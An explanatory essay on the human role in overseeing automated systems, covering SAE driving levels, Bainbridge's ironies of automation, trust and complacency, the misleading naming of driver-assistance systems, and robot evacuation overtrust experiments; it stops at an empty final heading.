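# The human role in overseeing and working with robots and autonomous systems

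## What is a person asked to do when a machine acts on its own?

Automation means giving machines work that people once did, but it seldom removes people altogether. An airliner on autopilot still has pilots, a power station has staff in its control room, and most cars that can steer themselves need a driver to watch the road. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined what these jobs demand and why capable people so often do them badly.

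More people now have a job of this kind. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed fifty years of one research journal and found automation spreading to settings where seconds count or mistakes are dangerous, to physical machines that act in the world, and to users without professional training. These trends are rough, since the paper drew them mainly from titles and abstracts, but the automated car fits all three. Unlike airline pilots, who are trained on the autopilot, owners of cars with automated steering have often had no training at all.

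### The human roles

An overseer is a person who must watch an autonomous system and correct, stop or replace it when needed. Many people who deal with such a system have other roles, and each role requires something different of them. Seven roles cover most cases.

| Role | What the person does | An everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct operator | Makes every control movement | Driving an ordinary car by hand |
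| Overseer who approves each action | Accepts or rejects a proposal before the machine acts on it | Reading an email reply that software has drafted, then pressing "send" |
| Overseer who watches and may intervene | Watches while the machine acts, and steps in if something goes wrong | Sitting at the wheel of a car that keeps its own lane and speed |
| Fallback | Does something else until the machine signals, then takes over | Reading in a car that drives itself through a traffic jam |
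| Remote helper | Assists a machine from somewhere else, often when it is stuck | Telling a stopped driverless taxi, from a control room, how to get round roadworks |
| Co-worker | Shares a task or a workspace with the machine | Packing boxes beside a robot arm |
| Bystander | Has no task, but has to deal with the machine's movements | Walking past a delivery robot on the pavement |

The roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An inattentive overseer only delays a machine that needs approval for each action, but lets mistakes through if the machine acts unless somebody intervenes. A person acting as a fallback is alerted by a takeover request, but may have to work out what is happening from scratch. One person can also pass through several roles in ten minutes. For example, a driver who steers by hand out of a side street becomes an overseer after switching on the automation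 on the motorway.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who spent much of his career on this subject, compared overseeing automation to management in a piece published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). He saw little sense in expecting a single model to describe the overseer's work because it involves so many functions.

### Four stages of automation

Calling a machine "automated" doesn't specify which part of the work it does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. An older, widely cited scale by Sheridan and Verplank placed automation on a single line of ten levels.

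A smoke alarm automates the first two stages. It senses particles in the air and treats a certain amount of them as a fire, and the people in the building decide what to do and do it. A navigation app also automates the third stage. It collects traffic reports, estimates journey times and selects a route, but the driver still steers. A car that holds its own lane and speed performs all four stages for those tasks.

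Dividing the task into stages shows what work is left for the person and where errors can enter. If the app's map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the route will be wrong even if the app calculates it correctly. A driver who handles only the last stage sees the instruction to turn left but not how the app produced it.

Parasuraman and his colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They wanted designers to consider the effects on people first: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. This order reflects their premise that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

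### The SAE driving levels

The car industry has its own scale, published by SAE International, an engineering society that issues voluntary standards. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of a document that first appeared in 2014, defines levels from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (a car that can drive everywhere in all conditions).

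For the person in the driver's seat, the main dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, says that anyone using a Level 2 feature is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while at Level 3 and above the person is not driving as long as the feature is on. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, gives a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

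At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. This need may arise "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, so the driver must be able to notice a failure unaided. The driver must also judge when to switch the system on and off, according to the standard's list of duties reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

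At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set limits, such as in a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the request leaves some time to get ready. If the driver does not respond, the car may stop in its lane, which is the example in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of the SAE text. Such an action, which the machine performs by itself because nobody has taken over, is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

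A Level 4 car never needs the person inside to take over, but it works only under limited conditions. PAVE gives the example of a local driverless taxi. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the occupant's role as "you ride". Some human work may move outside the car, since SAE's 2021 revision added terms for remote support, according to SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*.

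People misread the levels in predictable ways. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip. It also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever that person actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. Nor are the levels a safety standard. Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer, warned in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a car that does no more than meet the definition of Level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be safe. The Level 2 definition assumes that the human supervisor can intervene effectively, but whether they can is the key at that level, as Koopman wrote in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*.

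### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic case for doubting it, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates all of these cars. The five-page paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect.

Bainbridge began with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove him. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She conceded that the people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. The designer also automates only what he can work out how to automate, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Parasuraman and Riley made much the same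 complaint in a 1997 review, writing that careless automation turns the operator's role into a by-product.

What remains is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over just when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than normal running.

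Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves and what it is doing at that moment. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they readily recall only what they use often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. To learn the current state of the process, operators of manual plants would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift, but someone who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

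Bainbridge thought that people could not keep watch over a machine, although this seems the easier duty. She cited vigilance studies going back to Norman Mackworth's work of 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but someone must still notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator will not check closely on equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. The traditional answer is to make the operator write the readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

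A worse difficulty is that even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The plant's owners installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

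Bainbridge argued that automation paradoxically leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control can do. This leads to her "final irony", that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training because their operators get almost no practice.

She recommended different remedies for different plants. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond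 control.

Bainbridge based her argument on other researchers' studies, mostly of trained operators, and ran no experiment of her own for it. She claims that automation can take away the easy parts of a job and make the hard parts harder, but how much attention and skill people lose has to be measured. Her argument also does not show that automation does harm on balance. She cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Janssen and colleagues think the problem has become more urgent now that untrained people use automation where errors are dangerous. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to training and written procedures, which treat human variability as a liability although few of them would work without that variability.

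### Trust, reliance, complacency and automation bias

Four terms for what happens between a person and a machine sound alike and mean different things.

- Trust is a belief: that the machine will do what is needed in an uncertain situation.
- Reliance is something a person does: letting the machine act, or following its advice, without checking.
- Complacency is watching a machine less than its chance of failure warrants.
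- Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Suppose a pharmacist has a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. She trusts the program if she believes it will catch them, and she relies on it if she hands over the medicine without checking for herself. She may rely on a program she half doubts when the queue is long, or check the prescriptions herself on a quiet afternoon even though she trusts the program.

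Suppose she also has to review a sample of the program's results every week, and after a year without a fault she only skims them. Skimming is complacency if the program's chance of error calls for a proper reading, even in a week when every result is correct. Automation bias shows up in a particular wrong decision. She makes what researchers call an error of commission if the program recommends a substitute drug and she dispenses it, although the record in front of her lists an allergy to it. She makes an error of omission if the program displays no warning and she misses a clash she would have caught on her own.

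Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust guides reliance especially when a machine is too complex to understand completely. They also noted that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that people can rely on automation where it does not work or reject automation that does. Complacency and automation bias are harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. The pharmacist who misses the clash, for example, may do so because she has stopped looking. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded from a review of experiments that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

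## What do people expect a machine to be able to do, and why are they often wrong?

Anyone who uses a machine has some idea of what it can do and when it will fail. Psychologists call this a mental model. A crude one can be useful. Most people know that an electric kettle switches itself off when the water boils, and that is enough until somebody leaves the lid open and the kettle keeps boiling. Overseers need a more accurate model because their job is to step in when the machine fails. For example, a driver who believes the car will brake for a stopped lorry has no reason to brake first.

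People start forming a mental model of a machine before they use it. The buyer of a car with partial automation knows what the feature is called and may have seen advertisements for it. The buyer then learns more from the dashboard, the manual, perhaps a few minutes with a salesperson, and the first drives. People also fill gaps with guesses. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) mention a common but false belief among American car owners that government regulators had vetted the partial automation on the market.

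### Names

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has studied how much people infer from a driving system's name alone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. The survey covered five names then in use: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Each driver heard two of these names, chosen at random, without the brand or any description, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on.

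IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a survey about five names for partial automation systems, all of which require the driver to stay attentive. Of the people asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every activity in the survey, while the other four names differed much less from one another.

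People said more often that hands-off driving was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. That answer was wrong for Autopilot but partly right for Super Cruise, which Cadillac designed for hands-off driving under certain conditions.

Teoh assigned the names at random, so the survey is good evidence that a name changes what people expect. It is weaker evidence about why, because Tesla's Autopilot was already well known in 2018 and some people may have been reacting to its reputation rather than to the word. Few of the drivers had used such a system, so their answers are mostly first impressions.

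### What regular users believe

Owners can judge a system by their experience with it as well as by its name. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 604 owners by phone and online: 200 who regularly used Super Cruise, 202 who used ProPILOT Assist and 202 who used Autopilot. Many had owned their cars for more than two years, including 59% of the Autopilot group, 48% of the Super Cruise group and 30% of the ProPILOT Assist group.

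| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Think texting is safe with the system on (off) | 60% (2%) | 32% (3%) | 14% (2%) |
| Think looking away for more than a few seconds is safe with the system on (off) | 76% (9%) | 36% (4%) | 27% (5%) |
| Have had to step in suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |

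The first row describes conditional automation or better, which none of these cars had. Most of the people who were comfortable not watching were thinking of free-flowing traffic on a motorway-type road. Their belief is wrong for partial automation, although it has some basis because these systems perform best in those conditions.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points to marketing and design as reasons the groups differ so much. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The name Autopilot recalls an airliner's equipment, whereas "Assist" suggests that the driver is still doing the main job.

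The name cannot be the whole explanation, though. Autopilot was the most misleading name in Teoh's survey, but Super Cruise owners were the most willing to stop watching the road. Their cars did let them take their hands off the wheel, and they may have concluded that they could look away too. Mueller and colleagues suspected something like this but could not test it, because the groups of owners also differed in other ways. Super Cruise owners were older, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and a far higher share of ProPILOT Assist owners were women. People who want a self-driving car may also choose the brand whose advertising comes closest to offering one.

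### The California case over Tesla's names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, took Tesla to an administrative court over the names of its driving features. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. It also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but the cars could not drive themselves. The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and a judge heard the case in July 2025.

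The judge concluded that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend the dealer licence.

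Tesla went further than the DMV had asked. In January it discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, according to *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), an article on the trade site Electrek. Electrek noted that this also steered owners towards the paid Full Self-Driving subscription, so regulation may not have been the only reason.

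Tesla sued the DMV in February 2026 to overturn the decision and use both terms again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they did not make the car autonomous.

Tesla customers in California have brought a separate case over the same kind of claim. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to take up the question. The court has not decided whether Tesla misled them.

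In the owner survey, 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable not watching the road, even though they had presumably seen Tesla's statements of the system's limits. This is evidence against Tesla's defence, which assumes that clear statements of a machine's limits correct any false impression its name gives. The survey shows that the statements were not enough, though it doesn't prove that the name was to blame.

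### Robots with eyes, ears and voices

A robot's body, like its name, can mislead people about what it can do. In people and animals, eyes go with sight and ears with hearing, and someone who speaks fluently can nearly always understand a reply. A designer can give a robot one without the other. Its eyes may be painted on while its camera sits in its chest, or it may have no camera. Its voice may be a set of recordings that play whether or not anybody answers.

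*Advanced robotics and automation*, a policy brief from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), warns that workers may expect a robot with eyes to see and one with ears to hear. Human features in general may lead them to unconsciously attribute human qualities, such as reasoning, to the robot. When a social robot doesn't meet these expectations, the usual result is frustration. The brief gives the example of a social robot that has eyes and ears but can process only typed text. With an industrial robot, a worker who misjudges what the machine will do could be hit by it.

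The agency advises leaving out any human feature that doesn't help with the task. Some do help. In pick-and-place work, for example, people respond faster and more accurately to an arm that moves in a human-like way, because they can see from the motion where it is going. Decorative eyes don't help, because they give no information about what the robot can detect.

People disagree about who is at fault when someone expects too much of a human-like robot. One view is that people deceive themselves, because they readily "imagine greater competence than is actually present" in almost any device. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues accept that people have this tendency but hold designers responsible for taking it into account. That seems right, because designers can foresee a mistake that users often can't. *Overtrusting robots* describes children and older people as more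 vulnerable to it.

There is less evidence about the effect of a robot's human-likeness than about the effect of car names. Aroyo and colleagues' paper, which grew out of a workshop with 25 participants, lists the effect of human-likeness on trust as something researchers still need to understand. The EU-OSHA brief gives no figure for how much a pair of eyes raises expectations. Correcting people's expectations may not change their behaviour. In a staged emergency, people tended to follow a robot that had already behaved faultily.

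### Does it help to tell people the limits?

The obvious remedy is to explain what the machine can't do, traditionally in the manual, but manuals don't reach everybody. IIHS president David Harkey pointed out in 2019 that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". Drivers still used it with their hands off the wheel, including in some fatal crashes.

Teaching people directly works better, up to a point. In a second study that IIHS published in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. The car had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead, and lane centering, which steers. A small steering-wheel icon was green while the car was steering and grey when it had stopped steering because of road conditions. Half of the volunteers first had a brief introduction to the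 icons. All 80 then had to say whether each function was active and, if it wasn't, why.

Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane centering was inactive, while many of the trained ones could. So a short lesson can teach people to read a display. But even the trained group often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped. Most people in both groups also had trouble when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect.

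Knowing what the car depends on matters more to an overseer than knowing what its icon means. The icon shows a driver that the steering has stopped, but a driver who knows that the car depends on painted lane lines can see a worn stretch of road coming and get ready to steer. The lesson improved drivers' ability to read the icon much more than their knowledge of what the car depends on.

Teachers also have to choose what to stress, and two accurate accounts of the same car can leave different impressions. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes an experiment in Maryland that examined this effect. Drivers learned about a partly automated car from a printed quick-start guide, a video or a person. Each format had one version that stressed the driver's responsibility and the system's limits, and another that stressed the system's capabilities and how much work it would save. After the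 training but before the drive, the researchers asked the drivers what they thought of the system.

That timing leaves open whether the effect of a lesson lasts. The Mercedes study has the same gap, because the volunteers watched the videos soon after their introduction. A car maker can't learn from either study whether a ten-minute lesson at the dealership would still help drivers months later.

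### What experience teaches

The lesson may fade with daily use. The AAA Foundation (2023), an American road-safety research charity, found that as drivers gained experience with automated systems, they became more willing to give up control and more comfortable not monitoring closely. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. In the later part of the trial, volunteers were more likely to take their eyes off the road or their hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually.

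A change in what people believe the machine can do may not explain all of this. Drivers in the AAA Foundation's research also did more unrelated tasks as they got used to the cars, but automation made no clear difference to the increase. They may simply have relaxed in a familiar vehicle.

Still, people learn little about a system's limits from ordinary use. A hundred easy motorway trips are evidence that a car can handle easy motorway trips, but almost no evidence that it can handle a faded lane marking in the rain. Being surprised by the car may not be enough to correct drivers' expectations either. Autopilot users reported unexpected behaviour about twice as often as the other two groups, yet they were far more willing than ProPILOT Assist users to let the car drive unwatched. Mueller and colleagues did not report whether the drivers who had been surprised were also the cautious ones,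 so the surprise may have made some of them more careful.

People can also misunderstand why a system has stopped. Super Cruise and Autopilot have a lockout, which stops a driver who ignores warnings from switching the system back on. Seven drivers in the survey thought they had been locked out when the system had only paused or switched off in response to their own input, such as steering.

Drivers may learn more about what a system can do from its controls than from any warning. ProPILOT Assist keeps centring the car while the driver steers within the lane, whereas Autopilot's steering switches off when the driver takes over. Mueller and colleagues suggest that ProPILOT Assist's approach encourages drivers to take part in the steering. This might help explain the 12%, although they could not separate its effect from that of other differences between the groups in their survey.

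### Expecting too little

People can also underestimate a machine. They may then leave a useful system off or ignore it, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. According to the EU-OSHA brief, people who do use the system may watch it so closely that their other work suffers, and they may mistake a robot's routine behaviour for a fault if they can't tell the reason for it. If a factory robot looks human but fails to live up to its looks, workers may judge it less reliable than they otherwise would.

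Expecting too little of a machine does more harm with some machines than with others. A driver who expects too little of partial automation steers by hand or watches the road more carefully than necessary, and mainly loses some comfort. Mueller and colleagues describe the evidence that partial automation improves safety as mixed. A driver who switches off automatic emergency braking because it once braked for no reason loses protection in the next real emergency.

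A general warning not to trust the machine lowers expectations both where the machine works and where it fails. A specific warning is more useful, such as telling a driver that the car may not detect a vehicle beyond the crest of a hill. The driver then knows where to be ready to brake and has no reason to leave the system off everywhere else.

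## When does trust in a machine become too much?

A driver who knows that a car may fail to detect a stopped lorry still has to decide how closely to supervise the car on a particular road. That decision depends partly on how likely and how serious the driver thinks a failure would be. People can misjudge both, even when they know in general what the machine can't do.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See identified three grounds for trusting a machine: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A lorry driver may trust her satnav's performance because it has guided her well on two hundred trips. She may also trust its process because she knows that it combines a satellite position with a stored map. But if its purpose is to guide cars, the map may leave out the heights of bridges.

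Trust that has only one basis can be fragile. If the driver knows only that the satnav has always worked, one bad route may make her stop trusting it altogether. If she also knows why it failed, she can limit her doubts to roads with low bridges.

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and too high when it exceeds that. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system too much. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust can also be too low, which Lee and See call distrust. They give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

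Trust can also match a machine's average ability but be wrong in a critical situation. If a car steers very well on dry motorways but poorly in heavy rain, and its driver feels almost equally safe in both, the driver's trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because a large change in the car's ability produces only a small change in trust. They say trust has "functional specificity" when it distinguishes between a machine's functions, such as steering and braking, and "temporal specificity" when it follows changes in the machine's ability from moment to moment. A driver whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes warier when low sun shines into the camera and relaxes once the road turns away from the sun.

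A person can therefore trust a machine a lot without trusting it too much. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. One would expect the reverse. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they present this as something to investigate.

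### The chance of error and the cost of error

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, define over-trust as a misunderstanding of risk. The person underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* breaks the problem down similarly, using an equation for risk that, in its simplest form, multiplies the size of a loss by its probability.

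The same reasoning shows when it is worth checking a machine's work. Suppose a company's software reads invoices and pays them. A wrong payment loses the company £10,000, and it costs £5 of a clerk's time to check an invoice first. If a check always catches the error, checking pays when:

chance of error × loss > cost of checking

| What the clerk believes | Chance of error | Loss | Expected loss per invoice | Worth a £5 check? |
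| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £10 | Yes |
| Chance too low | 1 in 5,000 | £10,000 | £2 | No |
| Loss too low | 1 in 1,000 | £3,000 | £3 | No |
| Both a little too low | 1 in 1,500 | £6,000 | £4 | No |

In the last row, either mistake alone would leave the expected loss above £5, so the clerk would still check, but together the mistakes bring it below £5.

Each of these clerks makes the right decision given what he believes, so the company would do better to show him the software's error rate than to tell him to try harder. Experience may not correct his belief, because with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, a clerk has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors in his first 1,000 invoices.

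A costly mistake doesn't prove that anyone over-trusted the machine. If the error rate really were 1 in 5,000, leaving the invoices unchecked would be the right policy, and the company would still occasionally lose £10,000. Imperfect checks also change the calculation. At the true rate of 1 in 1,000, a check that catches only half of the errors saves £5 on average, which is what the check costs.

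Real losses are often harder to quantify. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) mentions a survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with mobility impairments. The children's average age was under nine, and most parents expected them to use the device for risky activities such as running, jumping or climbing.

### The evacuation-robot experiment

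In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and his colleagues tested whether people who had seen a robot make mistakes would follow it out of a building during an apparent fire.

In the study reported in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers were asked to follow a robot to a conference room, complete a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Most were college students, and they did not know the study's true purpose. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In some runs it led the volunteer into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

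Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit. The robot used its white arms to point to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs instead marked the doorway where the volunteer had come in.

All 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to ignore the robot.

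They then ran exploratory follow-ups with more obvious failures. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room during the emergency, with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most volunteers still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Published totals differ slightly. Robinette said in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (R&D World, 2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues count 40 who followed the robot or stood by it: 27 of the 29 who had seen it fail and all 13 who had not. On either count, everyone who left by the marked exit was in the follow-up runs.

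In the main study, all 13 people who saw the robot make mistakes still followed it, which shows that a recent, visible mistake is not enough to put most people off. The group was too small to show that everybody would follow the robot. If one person in five would normally refuse, there would still be about a 5% chance of 13 people in a row following it.

### Why did they follow it?

After the experiment, most participants said they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could have programmed it to mislead people. This is over-trust in the sense of underestimating the chance of error. But people often make up reasons after they have acted, and other explanations also fit this behaviour.

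The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. It had an official-sounding label, and it was the only thing in the corridor giving instructions. A related explanation is that people in emergencies become passive and accept most directions. Many participants did not notice the exit sign and looked almost only at the robot. Wagner and colleagues therefore question whether trust played any part, since a person who sees only one way out isn't choosing to trust the robot.

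Participants may also have believed they were safe. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. If they were right that nobody would let them come to harm, they risked nothing by following the robot. Participants followed it whether or not they found the emergency realistic, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people may misreport how frightened they were.

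The volunteers may have followed the faulty robot because they felt safe, in which case fewer people would follow it in a real fire. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes nearly the opposite, that feeling in danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. If so, people in a real fire would follow a faulty robot at least as readily as the volunteers did. Researchers can't settle the question by putting people in real danger.

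Finally, the volunteers might have thought that the robot's earlier mistakes had no bearing on the evacuation. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room could still have a correct list of fire exits. Most participants recognised the early mistake and may have judged it irrelevant. That judgement is reasonable for a robot that took a roundabout route, but much less so for one that a member of staff has just described as broken.

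Some volunteers reported that they hadn't noticed the exit sign, which makes passivity the most convincing explanation, at least for their behavior. The experiment strongly supports the claim that people will rely on a robot they have seen fail, but it is weaker evidence that they trust it. Repeating the evacuation with a human guide, or with a plain arrow on the wall, would help show how much the robot itself influenced them.

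### Later evacuation experiments

Later work suggests that a robot has less influence when other people are around. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions only one physical trial from outside Wagner's own group, in which about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. That trial came from research on crowds, whereas the 2016 volunteers had only the robot to guide them. In the simulations described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd running towards a different exit instead of the robot.

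A robot's behavior also affects whether people follow its guidance. Wagner describes a virtual experiment in which a robot that led people all the way to the exit persuaded more of them than a chain of robots that stood and pointed. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way.

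By 2023 nearly seventy people had taken part in a newer series of physical evacuations, again with an unexpected smoke alarm. Those experiments compare ways of guiding people and record measures such as walking speed and response time. They don't repeat the 2016 comparison between a robot that had guided well and one that had guided badly, so that result is still based on a small number of students in one building.

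### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers can ask people whether they trust a machine or watch whether they rely on it. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Nine used questions written for the study, seven used a validated scale, and eight combined several measures, such as questionnaires and observed behaviour. Ten did not define trust, which makes it hard to tell whether studies that disagree were measuring the same thing.

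Survey answers and people's decisions to use a robot can disagree even within one experiment. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used virtual mazes in which people chose whether to have a robot guide them. In this line of work, people went through one maze, filled in a survey and then decided whether to use the robot in a second maze.

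In one maze experiment, participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 for finishing quickly. Those whom the robot had guided badly reported less trust in it, but many used it again, and the share choosing it fell by only 30%. They explained in their comments that they thought a poor guide was better than none. In another version, the researchers described the maze as an emergency that participants would survive only by finding the exit in time. A single failure then cut the share who followed the robot by 50%, roughly in line with the fall in reported trust.

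Other experiments have also found a gap between how much people trust a robot and whether they do what it asks. Aroyo and colleagues describe one by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour made people rate it as less trustworthy but didn't make them less willing to obey it, even when its requests were odd or involved damaging property. Wagner and colleagues describe another in which a robot asked people outside a locked dormitory to let it in. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. Confidence in the robot doesn't explain this, though politeness or curiosity might.

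When researchers in the evacuation experiment asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. They seem to have inferred their trust from having followed it, so their answers add almost nothing to the record of who followed.

Wagner and colleagues set out conditions under which a choice reveals trust. The person must have a safe alternative whose outcome doesn't depend on the machine. The best outcome must come from relying on a machine that performs well, the next best from not relying on it, and the worst from relying on one that fails. The person must also believe the machine is likely enough to perform well. In the bonus maze, people saw no good alternative to the robot. In the smoke-filled corridor there was one, but many people didn't notice it.

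Observing how overseers behave is the better way to predict whether they will catch a mistake. Questionnaires and interviews are more useful for finding out why an overseer failed to check the machine, which matters because someone who believes it is infallible needs a different remedy from someone who doubts it but has no time to check.

### What restores trust after an error

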